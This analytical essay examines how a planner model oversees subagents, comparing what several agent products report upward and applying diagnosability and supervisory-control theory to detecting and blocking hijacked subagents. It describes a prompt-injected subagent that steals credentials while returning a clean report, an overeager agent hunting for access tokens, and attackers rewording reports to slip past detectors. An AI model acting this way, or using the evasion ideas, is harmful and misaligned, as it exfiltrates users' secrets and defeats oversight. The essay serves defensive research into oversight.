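# What a supervising model must observe for hierarchical agent oversight to work

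## What does a planner see of its subagents today?

Hierarchical agent oversight is the supervision of AI agents by another AI agent. The supervising model, or planner, splits a job into subtasks, hands each one to a subagent, and uses what comes back to decide what to do next. In most current products, the planner gets back a single message written by the subagent. Whether it can notice that a subagent has strayed from its task or been taken over by an attacker depends on what else reaches the planner or a monitor that watches on its behalf.

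Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model only produces text, so to open a file or fetch a web page, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software, which developers call the runtime or harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. All of that text has to fit into the model's *context window*, the amount it can read at one time. Engineers measure the window in *tokens*, pieces of text that are usually a little shorter than a word. A subagent is a separate model instance with its own context window and tools. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents to browser tabs, which let a person follow a tangent without losing the main thread.

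The arrangement is now common. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, wrote in March that many coding agents support it and linked to documentation from several vendors.

### One delegation, step by step

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a planner delegates by calling a tool named Agent and writing a prompt for the new subagent. Anthropic tells developers that this prompt is the only content they pass from parent to subagent, so it has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision the work depends on. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists the standing material that the software adds, including the subagent's own system prompt, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's state, among other things. The user's conversation with the planner is not on the list, except for a *fork*, a subagent that starts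 with a copy of that conversation. So if a user told the planner earlier to stay away from the production database, an ordinary subagent learns of it only if the planner repeats it or the instruction files already contain it.

The subagent then runs its own loop of tool calls and results, by default in the background while the planner does other work. It can start subagents of its own, down to three layers below the main conversation. The planner can send a correction midway, which the subagent treats as normal task direction, but the planner has little to base one on. If the user asks about progress, the planner reports that the subagent is still running.

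When a subagent finishes, "only its final message returns to the parent", in Anthropic's words, and its tool calls and their results stay behind. Forks also send back only a result, even though they inherit everything when they start. Claude Code adds a header to the report stating that any instructions or approvals inside it are the subagent's words and carry no authority from the user. It also scans the report for text that imitates the software's own messages or mentions permission settings. If it finds such text, it breaks up the imitation with a backslash, adds a warning line, or does both, but it never deletes or rewords anything. Anthropic says it does this because the subagent may have read files and web pages that the user never reviewed, and these can contain instructions aimed at the main conversation.

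These precautions limit what a report can do to the planner, but they give the planner no more information about the run. Claude Code's auto mode goes further by having a classifier review a subagent's work before delivery. According to Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on most plans would start in that mode from 14 August 2026.

### What other products send up

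H Company, whose agents operate web browsers, uses the same rule. Its manager agent waits for the subagents to finish, and H Company tells developers that the manager gets only each subagent's final answer, "not its scrollback or intermediate observations". It advises that a good answer include its data, source addresses and caveats. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on a framework for personal agents, describes a planner that receives the result without the reasoning trace. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends that subagents return summaries instead of raw intermediate output. OpenAI documents one kind of event that reaches the parent workflow besides the summary, which is the error passed up when an action fails because a Codex run cannot ask anyone for a fresh approval.

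Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, also adds only the subagent's final summary to the planner's context. Its runtime instructs each subagent to cover what it did, what it found, which files it modified and what problems it met. Hermes differs in that the runtime also reports some facts itself, without relying on the subagent. According to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, if a subagent starts a background process, such as a program that watches a build, and then finishes, Hermes kills the process. It lists the process as terminated in the notice to the planner, which corrects any claim in the summary that "the watcher is running". The runtime also flags a subagent that ran out of its turn budget. If the process that owns a running delegation crashes, Hermes records the outcome as unknown, because it cannot prove whether side effects outside the system took place.

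OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, makes the same split within a single message. Its *Sub-agent announce* documentation lists the fields sent to the planner. The result field holds the subagent's final visible text and never includes tool output. The runtime sets the status field to ok, error, timeout or unknown. This status is "not inferred from model text", so nothing the subagent writes can change a timeout to ok.

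But OpenClaw gives the status `ok` to a successful subagent even if its final reply is empty, so `ok` means only that the run ended without a technical failure. A subagent that did something nobody asked for and then finished cleanly would also get `ok`.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (October 2026), a research design, requires more from subagents. They send up a status, a request (to finish, to change the task or its resources, or to abandon the path) and a piece of evidence. The prompt tells the subagent to quote the relevant tool output verbatim and add no conclusions of its own. For checking a finding, this is much better than a bare summary. But the subagent still chooses which output is relevant, and the planner still can't see what the subagent leaves out.

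### The record that the planner does not read

Short returns do not mean that the rest of the run is lost. Every product below keeps a fuller record somewhere.

| Developer and product | Where the rest of the run is | Who gets a pointer to it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | A transcript file for each subagent, which the software deletes after 30 days by default | The planner gets the ID of most subagents, and the file name contains that ID |
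| H Company | A session for each subagent, open to inspection during and after the run | The developer, through a list of session IDs |
| Nous Research, Hermes | A live log for each task, with tool calls and results; new dispatches prune directories older than 7 days | The planner, when it dispatches the task |
| OpenClaw | A transcript on disk | The planner, in a line of statistics below most results |
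| OpenAI, Codex | A thread for each subagent | The user, who can switch to it with a command |

A pointer to a subagent's transcript is useful only if the planner reads the transcript. Hermes discourages this by telling its planner to finish any work that doesn't depend on the subagents and then end its turn, rather than poll transcripts while it waits. OpenClaw gives the planner a tool for fetching a subagent's history, but the tool cuts text blocks at 4,000 characters and caps the returned messages at 80 kilobytes, so the planner may get a shortened record. In Claude Code, the planner can also resume a finished subagent and question it, since the subagent keeps its full history, but the answer is still the subagent's own account.

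### Why the return is short

The main reason is the planner's context window. A language model relates every token in its context to every other token, which makes on the order of n² pairs for n tokens, and Anthropic argues that the model gets worse at tracking these pairs as the text grows. In tests where a model must find one fact in a long text, recall falls as the text gets longer, which engineers call context rot. OpenAI also describes context pollution, where useful information is buried under test logs, stack traces and exploration notes. Delegation keeps that material out of the planner's context. By Anthropic's figures, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If it uses 40,000 tokens and returns 2,000, the planner receives a twentieth of the volume. *SemaClaw* points out that the planner's context need not grow in proportion to the complexity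 of the task.

*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a case where this isolation failed. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had four Claude Code subagents working on one codebase. Three of them took roughly twelve, seven and five and a half minutes, so running them in parallel saved about half the time. Then the planner suggested checking on the agents, and Garg agreed. The tool it used returned a subagent's full raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, instead of a short status. A further status check did the same. This text stayed in the planner's context for every later turn.

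Garg concludes that the main value of subagents is to protect the planner's working memory, and wrote a standing rule against fetching a full transcript to answer a lightweight question. The evidence is thin, as Garg admits. The transcript dumps did happen, but the claim that status checks used the most tokens in the session comes from the planner's own account of its mistake, and no token counts support it. The rule still allows a short look at a particular part of a log.

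Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives similar advice as a way to reduce costs. *AGENTCOST01-BP04 Design agent hierarchies and delegation patterns that reduce coordination overhead* lists supervisor check-ins after each sub-step as an anti-pattern. It recommends that workers complete multi-step subtasks alone and return one structured result with a confidence score. The supervisor then accepts or rejects that result without working through the problem again. AWS suggests an alert when the supervisor's tokens exceed, for example, 15 percent of the workers', but it offers no measurements to support that threshold.

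I would not dismiss any of this: a planner that has lost track of its plan is a poor supervisor too.

 

The reasons above all concern how well and how efficiently the planner does its job, and none addresses what the planner can no longer detect. AWS comes closest, since it pairs the workers' autonomy with a policy on which tools each may call. Such a policy limits what a worker can do, but it doesn't show the supervisor what the worker did with the tools it had.

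### Four causes of off-task behaviour

A subagent is off task when it does something its assignment did not authorise, even if no harm follows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, names four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and they also apply to subagents.

An *overeager* agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve. In one example adapted from Anthropic's internal log of such incidents, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens.

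In an *honest mistake*, an agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or someone else's branch for its own. Garg's session probably included one, though nothing broke. A subagent ran a command that sets aside uncommitted changes across a whole repository and later restores them, while other subagents were writing files in the same place.

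In a *hijacking*, instructions planted in a file, web page or tool output redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. This technique is usually called prompt injection. A *misaligned model* pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, although it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

Anthropic's defence is to block the action in all four cases. The cause matters more for a planner that reads only reports. An overeager subagent may well mention the extra step, because the step was meant to help. A subagent that made an honest mistake will describe what it believes it did, and subagents' accounts also contain plain errors. A hijacked subagent may be following an instruction to keep quiet, and a misaligned model could do so without being told to. The right response also depends on the cause. After an overreach,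 the planner can tighten the assignment and perhaps keep the result, but after a hijacking it has to treat the report itself as text that an attacker may have influenced.

### Two meanings of "observability"

Engineers who want to know what their agents are doing usually ask for observability, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In software, the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for instrumenting applications, describes it as the ability to understand a system by asking questions about it, without knowing its inner workings. This requires the application to emit telemetry: logs (timestamped messages), metrics (numbers aggregated over time), and traces (records that follow one request through all the services that handle it). A team improves observability in this sense by recording more or by making the records easier to search.

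The older meaning comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system using measurements. Rudolf Kálmán introduced it for linear systems. It measures how well someone can infer a system's hidden internal state from its outputs. Suppose an observer receives only an aircraft's altitude. The observer can work out the rate of climb from successive readings, but can't work out the heading, no matter how many readings there are or how often they are taken.

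Whether a planner can detect a hijacked subagent is a question of observability in the control-theory sense, meaning what the planner can infer from the signals it receives. A system can have good telemetry and little of this kind of observability. Hermes logs tool calls and their results, but its planner works from a summary, so what the planner can infer depends on that summary. Conversely, a planner may be able to answer a question from one well-chosen signal that it couldn't answer from a gigabyte of logs.

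### A small example

We can make this question exact with a case that has only five possible events. A user wants a summary of a web page, and the planner gives the job to one subagent. The user has also named an address where the subagent may post the summary.

| Symbol | Event |
| :- | :- |
| r | The subagent reads the web page |
| w | The subagent writes the summary to a file |
| d | The subagent returns the message "done" to the planner |
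| x | The subagent sends a request that posts data to an outside address |
| k | The subagent reads a file of credentials, such as passwords or access keys |

The assignment permits two runs. In r w d, the subagent reads the page, writes the summary to a file and reports back. In r x w d, it also posts the summary to the user's address before saving the file, which it can do because the text is already in its context.

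Now suppose someone has planted an instruction in the page. The subagent reads the page, opens the credentials file and posts its contents, using the same kind of request it would have used for the summary. It then completes the assignment as usual, and the summary in the file may be accurate. This run is r k x w d, where x, like an entry in some network logs, records that a request was sent but not what it contained.

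Under result-only reporting, the planner receives d whether the full sequence was r w d, r x w d, or r k x w d.

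## When can misbehaviour be detected at all from what the planner sees?

Result-only reporting removes every event except d. Control theorists call this kind of removal a *projection*. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) defines it one event at a time. Each kind of event is either visible or invisible to the observer, and the observation is the run's visible events in their original order. If only x and d are visible, the projection P gives P(r k x w d) = x d.

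A projection removes hidden events without leaving gaps, so an observer who receives x d does not learn that three other events took place. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes an observer who can count steps because it receives a symbol at each one, blank if nothing visible happened. Counting would separate the runs in the example, since they have three, four and five events. But a real subagent may read a page in two parts or save its file twice, so honest runs also vary in length, and the count can suggest misbehaviour but not prove it.

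Observation can also merge events. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhao, Yin and Li, 2022) uses a mask that maps each event to a symbol or to nothing, and an observer can't distinguish two events that share a symbol. The event x already works this way, because it stands for both posting the summary and posting the credentials.

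### Certainty within a bounded delay

Sampath and colleagues gave the standard definition of diagnosability in 1995. It first specifies which events count as faults, and in the example only k does. The observer then considers every run that fits the observation so far. If all of those runs contain a fault, the observer can be certain that one occurred. If none does, the observer can rule out a fault, and if only some do, the observer does not know whether one occurred.

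A system is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, whenever at least n events follow a fault, every run with the same observation also contains a fault. Formally, if P(x) is the observation produced by a sequence x, then for every sequence s that ends in a fault and every continuation t of at least n events, every possible sequence u with P(u) = P(st) contains a fault.

The bound n rules out some systems in which every fault eventually shows. In an example from Bollig, a fault always leads to a visible signal, but the system can first produce any number of normal-looking steps, so whatever deadline the observer sets, some faults will still be hidden when it passes. A planner needs a deadline because it has to accept or reject a result at some point.

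Diagnosability is a property of the whole set of runs a system can produce. Nobody can establish it from one transcript, because the definition compares runs with each other. A system is not diagnosable if any fault can stay hidden, even if most faults are obvious.

### Tasks that end

Control theorists usually assume a system that never stops, but a subagent's task does, which opens a loophole in the definition of diagnosability. In r k x w d, only three events follow the fault. If we set n = 4, no continuation is long enough for the condition to apply, so the example counts as diagnosable even though the planner sees only d.

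The usual repair is to let a finished system keep repeating an event that changes nothing, but it matters whether the observer can see that event. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) adds invisible loops at the states where a system has stopped, reasoning that they cannot affect diagnosability because they leave the observation unchanged. Zhang (2026), in *A remark on diagnosability verification*, gives a counterexample to the same assumption in a 2011 paper by Moreira, Jesus and Basilio. Zhang's system satisfies the definition of diagnosability before the invisible loop is added but fails it afterwards, because the loop makes a short faulty run long enough for the definition to cover it. An invisible loop also violates the usual diagnosability test's assumption that no system runs forever without producing a visible event.

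For a subagent, the natural choice is a visible event e, meaning "finished", that repeats forever after d. The hijacked run becomes r k x w d e e e... This closes the loophole, and with only d and e visible, the planner sees d e e e... in all three cases, however long it waits.

The event e has to correspond to something the planner learns. OpenClaw's status field would work, since the runtime sets it when a run ends. A subagent that can crash unnoticed must be modelled differently, because its silence could mean it is still working.

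### The same three runs under four logs

The table shows what the planner receives from each run under four choices of visible events. It leaves out the repeated e, which the planner always sees.

| Visible events | Summary only (r w d) | Summary and permitted post (r x w d) | Hijacked (r k x w d) | Does the planner learn of the hijacking? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| d | d | d | d | No |
| x, d | d | x d | x d | No |
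| r, x, w, d | r w d | r x w d | r x w d | No |
| k, d | d | d | k d | Yes, as soon as k occurs |

When x and d are visible, the planner has a network log that shows only that a request went out. If no request appears, the planner can rule out the hijacking, because in this model every hijacked run sends one. But a request could be either the permitted post or the theft, so the planner can never confirm a theft from the log. If the log also recorded what each request contained, x would split into two events and the planner could detect the theft.

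In the third row, the planner sees four of the five kinds of event but still cannot detect the misbehaviour. Deleting k, the credential read, from r k x w d leaves r x w d, which the assignment permits. Any log that omits k and adds no detail to the other events will therefore fail. A single line recording the credential read is enough to reveal the misbehaviour.

What the planner needs to see also depends on what it asked for. Suppose the user had named no address, so that r w d was the only permitted run. Any outgoing request would then prove that something had gone wrong, and the bare network log would be enough to detect it, though too late to keep the data in. A narrower assignment can therefore make up for a poorer log, because each visible event reveals more when the worker is allowed to do less. AWS's advice on delegation doesn't mention this benefit of tight tool policies.

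### Searching for a matching pair

Three runs are easy to compare by hand, but a system with loops has infinitely many. Engineers therefore test such a system by running two copies of its model side by side, a construction called the *twin plant*.

In Yin's version, both copies must take a visible event together, while an invisible event moves only one of them. The two copies have therefore always produced the same observations. The test then looks for a loop in which one copy has had a fault and the other has not. If there is one, the copies can go round it forever, so the fault stays hidden past any deadline and the system is not diagnosable. Otherwise, the system is diagnosable.

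In the example with x, d and e visible, each copy reads the page. The second copy then takes k alone, since k is invisible. Both take x together, each writes its file, and both take d together. They then take e together repeatedly, which forms a loop with one clean copy and one faulty copy, so the system fails the test. If k is also visible, the second copy can take k only if the first takes it too, and then the first copy is no longer clean, so the search finds no such loop.

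The running time depends on the number of pairs. A model with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs, which a computer can search quickly. The older method tracks the set of all states the system might be in, and 1,000 states have 2^1000 possible sets, a number with 302 digits. *Diagnosability Verification for Automata and Petri Nets* (Miao, Jančar and colleagues) reports that researchers proposed the two-copy idea in 2001 and refined it into an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of states. The paper shows that a substantially faster algorithm would refute a well-established conjecture in complexity theory.

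Running time that grows with the square of the number of states becomes a problem when a system has several interacting parts. With k parts of n states each (k here is a number, not the credential read), the simplest method takes time on the order of n^(2k). Five parts with ten states each give 100,000 combined states and up to ten billion pairs of them. Splitting detection across several observers makes the test even harder.

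### Odds instead of certainty

A planner that reads free text can seldom be certain whether a subagent has been hijacked, because honest and hijacked subagents can both write almost any sentence. It can still estimate how much more often a given observation comes up in hijacked runs than in honest ones, or the reverse.

Let G(o) be the probability that a good run produces observation o, and B(o) the probability that a bad run does. The *total variation distance* between G and B is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of observations. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when no observation can come from both.

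A detector raises an alarm with some probability a(o) after seeing o. Its true-positive rate, the share of bad runs it flags, is the sum of B(o)a(o) over all observations. Its false-positive rate, the share of good runs it flags, is the sum of G(o)a(o). Subtract one from the other and the result is the sum of (B(o) − G(o))a(o). Since a(o) lies between 0 and 1, that sum is largest for a detector that always raises an alarm where B(o) exceeds G(o) and never does otherwise. The value it then reaches is exactly the total variation distance. So for every possible detector:

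true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

The inequality is old and general. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) reviews its use in arguments against software that tries to recognise AI-written text. In that setting, the distance between human and AI writing shrinks as models write more like people.

Suppose that 5% of good runs and 20% of hijacked runs return an odd-looking report, and that reports differ in no other way. The distance is then 0.15. A detector that may falsely flag at most 5% of good runs can catch at most 5% + 15% = 20% of hijacked runs, which it does by flagging every odd-looking report.

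Hijackings are also rare, which makes the alarms hard to use. If one run in 1,000 is hijacked, 100,000 runs include 100 hijacked ones. The detector flags 20 of these, but it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 good runs, so only about 0.4% of its 5,015 alarms are real.

With a stricter setting, the detector could catch 60% of the hijackings only by also flagging half of the ordinary-looking reports, and its false-positive rate would rise to 52.5%. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) makes the same point about AI-written text, that moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other and leaves the overlap unchanged.

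The bare network log does not make the example system diagnosable, but it can still help detect hijackings statistically. Every hijacked run sends a request. If only 1% of good runs also send one, to post their summary, the distance is 0.99, and a detector that flags every request catches every hijacking with 1% false alarms. At one hijacking per 1,000 runs, about one alarm in eleven is real, so a person could investigate them. If 90% of good runs post their summary, the distance falls to 0.1 and the log is nearly useless.

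Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, warns against confusing proving a violation with guessing well on average, which may be easy even when no single record can prove a violation. For two finite models with a probability on each step, Chen and Kiefer (2014), in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, show how to check efficiently whether the total variation distance between them is exactly 1, meaning that an observer can almost always tell them apart. They also show how to approximate the distance to any desired precision, although deciding whether it exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, so probably infeasible for large models.

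### A summary cannot add evidence

Most planners read a summary instead of the full log. Anyone with the log can summarise it by the same method and apply a summary detector to the result with the same accuracy. The best detector for logs is therefore at least as good as the best detector for summaries, and the distance between summaries of good and bad runs is never larger than the distance between the logs. This is known as the data-processing inequality.

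For example, suppose that 20% of good runs and all hijacked runs send a request. A log that records requests gives a distance of 0.8. If the summary mentions the request in only half of the runs that send one, then 10% of good summaries and 50% of hijacked ones mention it, and the distance drops to 0.4. If the summary is always "done", the distance is 0. A more intelligent planner can make better use of the summary that gives 0.4, but it cannot raise that distance.

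Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, treats a violation as supported if every run that fits the available records breaks the rule, ruled out if none does, and unknown otherwise. Deleting a record can only let more runs fit, so it may change either of the first two verdicts to "unknown", but it can never change "supported" to "ruled out" or the reverse.

The argument compares a summary with the material its writer worked from. A subagent's report may include information missing from the log, such as how the subagent understood an ambiguous instruction. The log and the report together can therefore contain more evidence than the log alone, though never more than the run itself contained.

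A summary may also help a reader who would get lost in the log. The bound applies to the best possible reader, and actual readers fall short of it. Xu measured this shortfall in a test where an assistant gave a user a personal detail and a monitor had to decide whether it came from another customer's record. Xu built the cases so that the distance was known exactly, and scored nine language models by averaging the share of leaks they blocked and the share of clean replies they approved. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

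At distance 0, the leaked detail was as plausible as the true one, so all nine models necessarily scored at chance. At distance 1, the leaked detail was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that told the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8% at distance 1, but made no difference at distance 0.

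The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind those of late 2026, so I would not rely on the 60.9% as a measure of current monitors. The result at distance 0 does not depend on how capable the model is, because no reader can beat chance there.

Xu also tested two ways of going beyond the single record. Some monitors had to predict how the assistant would have replied if the other customer's data had been different, and compare the two replies. They scored 50.4%. When Xu ran the assistant a second time with different data and gave the monitors both replies and the comparison rule, they scored 90.0%. A planner that reasons longer about whether a summary looks right is like the monitors that had to predict the second reply. To get evidence comparable to a real second reply, it has to open the transcript, query the runtime or run the subtask again.

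### Agents without a finite model

The test for diagnosability needs a list of everything the subagent could do, and nobody has such a list for a language model. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 200,000 has up to 10^1,000,000 possible contexts, not counting the files and web pages it can reach. Bollig calls a system *black-box* when no reliable model of it exists and an observer can only watch it run.

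With more expressive mathematical models, testing for diagnosability soon becomes computationally hard or impossible. *Diagnosability of labeled max-plus automata* (Zhang and Raisch, 2021) reports that the problem is already PSPACE-complete for automata with clocks, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Miao and colleagues prove that for Petri nets whose counters can grow without limit, no algorithm can decide even a weaker version of diagnosability in every case.

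The list of faults is open-ended too. A log of credential-file reads catches k, but the same password may also be in an environment variable or an old error message, and an attacker will use whichever source the log doesn't cover. So at most, one can certify that a subagent built on a language model is diagnosable for particular faults under a particular log, not for misbehaviour in general.

Proving that detection is impossible takes far less, because one good run and one hijacked run that look the same to the planner are enough. A tester can produce such a pair by recording the message an honest subagent returns, then hijacking another subagent and having it return the same message. With result-only reporting, the planner therefore cannot detect this hijacking with certainty, however capable it is and however the model works internally.

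The planner can also be certain of a fault when the surrounding software makes a trustworthy record of an event k that no permitted run contains. Han insists that a missing record doesn't show that the event never happened, so a log without k clears the subagent only if the log covers every file read.

Han tested these ideas on teams of language-model agents without any finite model of them. In each of 288 runs, Han deliberately broke one rule for passing on, accepting, storing or acting on information. A model that saw only the public outputs identified the broken rule in 76 runs (26.4%). With the frameworks' internal records, it did so in 182 (63.2%). The internal records exposed every case in which a message did not reach an agent, but the model still failed to recognise most faults in accepting evidence and in keeping shared state.

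Giving the model more records did not make it withhold judgement when it should. In a second test, Han deleted the decisive records from 768 cases, so that the right answer was "unknown". With a general prompt, the model still gave a definite verdict in 576 of them. Prompts that defined sufficient evidence mostly prevented this, but left many cases without a valid answer.

The total variation bound and the argument about summaries apply to any two distributions, so neither needs a finite model. But nobody knows the total variation distance for a real subagent, and testing can only put a lower bound on it. A detector that catches 60% of hijackings with 5% false alarms proves that the distance is at least 0.55 for the runs in the test. If every detector tested fails, the distance may still be large, and a better detector might succeed.

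In an early version of Xu's benchmark, two frontier models certified that none of the 40 sets of cases contained a clue to which reply was the leak. A simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, and the correction overturned three findings. A claim that the evidence is missing should therefore rest on how the system works, such as which events the software deletes, and not on a model's impression that two sets of reports look alike.

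The distance also changes with the attack. If attackers learn that 20% of their hijacked subagents write odd-looking reports, they can revise the wording until the figure is 5%, the same as for good runs. The distance is then 0, and a detector that used to perform well becomes useless. Better wording cannot hide k, however, if the software records it reliably.

One way to detect unlisted faults is to learn what normal runs look like and flag anything else. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) compared this method with checks that agents wrote themselves. The agents wrote programs for five kinds of task and included checks meant to detect trouble. The programs then ran on their own in environments that the researchers had changed. Codex's checks missed 52% and 55% of failures in two arcade games, 64% in managing a simulated online service, and 89% in compiling reports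 from a set of apps, but they caught all eight failures in a survival game.

A general monitor that had learned from 20 normal episodes of each program missed only 5%, 18% and 0% of failures in the first three tasks. But it raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. In the reporting task it missed 61% of failures, because the changes affected formats, identities and nested structure that it didn't record. This suggests that anomaly detection can help a planner catch faults nobody listed in advance, but only if they affect something the monitor records, and that it will also raise many alarms about harmless changes.

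Some faults leave no trace because nothing has triggered them yet. In *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, Zhu and Chang (2026) planted faults in a simulated hotel-pricing agent and watched only its aggregate behaviour. A fault's visibility depended more on how often the agent entered the affected situations than on how many situations the fault affected. Where the agent never entered them, their method returned no verdict. A planner could use the same rule. If a monitor has only watched a subagent read harmless pages, the subagent's clean record is no evidence about what it does when a page contains planted instructions.

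## What must be visible to stop harm before it happens?

Diagnosability allows some delay between a fault and the planner becoming certain of it. In the run r k x w d, any delay is too long, because the passwords go out in the step right after the subagent reads them. To prevent the theft, something must refuse the request x before it leaves, and it must be able to tell x from a permitted request at that moment.

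### What a supervisor can forbid

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed the theory of such decisions, known as *supervisory control*, in the 1980s. In the version set out in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989), a *plant* generates events on its own, and a *supervisor* watches them and keeps updating the list of events that may come next. The supervisor can forbid an event but cannot make one happen. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) explains that this is why the theory uses "supervisor" rather than "controller", which usually means something that forces an action.

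In agent oversight, the plant is the subagent together with its tools. The supervisor can be the planner, a monitor, or a short program that sits between the subagent and its tools.

A supervisor can block *controllable* events but not *uncontrollable* ones. Ramadge and Wonham's examples of uncontrollable events include a machine breaking down and a network losing a packet. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the theory to language-model agents, treats tool calls as controllable and tool results and human decisions as uncontrollable. For example, the software can block a web page from being fetched but can't control what the page contains.

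An event can also be uncontrollable because the supervisor is in the wrong place. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, and notes that a check can evaluate only the actions that pass through it. If the subagent can send a request by another path, no policy in the check will stop that request.

A rule is a set of runs that the user is willing to accept. Let L be the set of runs the system can produce and A the set the rule allows. Both include unfinished runs, so if A contains r w d, it also contains r w and r. With U for the set of uncontrollable events, the rule is controllable if

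A U ∩ L ⊆ A

If an uncontrollable event can follow an allowed run, the run that includes that event must be allowed too. Lima (2002), in *Discrete Event Dynamic Systems*, puts it as "If you cannot prevent it, then it should be legal".

So far, the example's rule has allowed only r w d and r x w d. Suppose the supervisor can block x but not k, perhaps because the subagent's programs read files without any check. The rule is then not controllable, because it allows r but not r k, and the supervisor cannot stop k from following r. No supervisor with this limit can enforce the rule, however much it sees.

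A supervisor may still be able to enforce a weaker rule that allows the read but forbids any request after it. The example needs one more run to show this, r k w d, in which a hijacked subagent reads the credentials, fails to post them, and finishes the assignment. The new rule allows r w d, r x w d and r k w d, and forbids r k x.

If the supervisor could not block x either, it would have to block r, and the subagent could never read the page. A check that looks only at the next action would allow r, because reading a page breaks no rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that runtime monitors for agents give guarantees for only one step or a short horizon. Ramadge and Wonham's method works backwards from the forbidden runs, so the supervisor also avoids any point from which uncontrollable events alone can lead to harm.

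This approach does not need a model of how the subagent thinks, because a designer can let L contain every sequence of tool calls the software can execute, including many that no real subagent would try. A supervisor that keeps all these sequences within the rule also keeps the real subagent within it, though it may block some actions needlessly.

### Two runs that need opposite decisions

A supervisor with a partial view of a run s must base its decision on the observation P(s). *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) therefore defines such a supervisor as a function from observations to sets of permitted events, where every set must include all the uncontrollable events. The supervisor makes the same decision after any two runs that produce the same observation.

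Feng Lin and Wonham drew the consequence in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). A rule is *observable* if two allowed runs that look the same never require opposite decisions about the next controllable event. Formally, for all runs s and s′ in A with P(s) = P(s′), and every controllable event σ:

if sσ is in A and s′σ is in L, then s′σ is in A

Here sσ means the run s followed by σ. So if the rule allows σ after s, it must also allow σ after s′ whenever σ is possible there.

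The main theorem states that a supervisor can hold the system to exactly the runs in A if and only if A is both controllable and observable. It assumes that A is not empty, lies within L, and contains every initial part of each of its runs. Wonham and colleagues credit the theorem to Lin and Wonham and also to Cieslak, Desclaux, Fawaz and Varaiya, who published in the same year.

A stronger version also guarantees that the supervisor never leaves a task stuck halfway. The designer marks which runs count as complete and chooses which of those to keep. Every allowed run must then be able to reach completion, which is why the example needed r k w d. Without it, a subagent that had read the credentials and could not post them would have no next step. The one added condition is that the designer must keep any complete run that is the beginning of a longer kept run.

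The proof that the conditions suffice also shows how to build the supervisor. After observing t, the supervisor permits a controllable event if at least one allowed run that produces t can continue with that event and still be allowed. Observability guarantees that this rule never permits a forbidden run.

In the example, if the supervisor sees r, x, w and d but not k, it cannot tell the run r from the run r k. The rule allows x after r but forbids it after r k, so the rule is not observable. The supervisor can block every request, which stops the theft but also the posts that the user asked for, or it can permit every request and let the passwords leak. Blocking at random does not help, because a supervisor that blocks 30% of requests this way stops 30% of the thefts and 30% of the permitted posts.

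If k is visible, the supervisor can tell r from r k. It permits x after r and withdraws permission as soon as it sees k. The subagent can then produce r w d, r x w d and r k w d, exactly as the rule requires. In this small system, k is the only event that has to be visible.

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), makes decisions of this kind. For example, it refuses a tool call if the rules require an authentication call first and the agent has not made one. The rule "No outgoing request after a credential read" has the same form, except that the earlier action forbids the later one instead of being required for it.

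Testing whether a rule is observable takes time polynomial in the number of states, according to Wonham and colleagues. If a rule fails the test, finding a good observable replacement is much harder, and no polynomial-time method can always construct the supervisor unless P = NP.

### Looking inside the request

The supervisor can also enforce the rule by inspecting the request. If the software can see the destination and contents before anything leaves, x splits into two controllable events, xs and xc. The event xs posts the summary to the user's address, and xc is any post with other contents or another destination. The supervisor always permits xs and always forbids xc. Neither decision depends on the past, so the supervisor doesn't need to observe k.

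*CARE* (2026) takes this approach to shell commands, the text commands an agent uses to operate a computer. Before a command takes effect, CARE examines its syntax and meaning, the file paths involved, and evidence about provenance.

A single shell command can read a file and send it to an address. Because both steps happen inside one tool call, a supervisor that waits for a record of the read will be too late to stop the send. It has to catch both steps in the text of the command, before the command runs.

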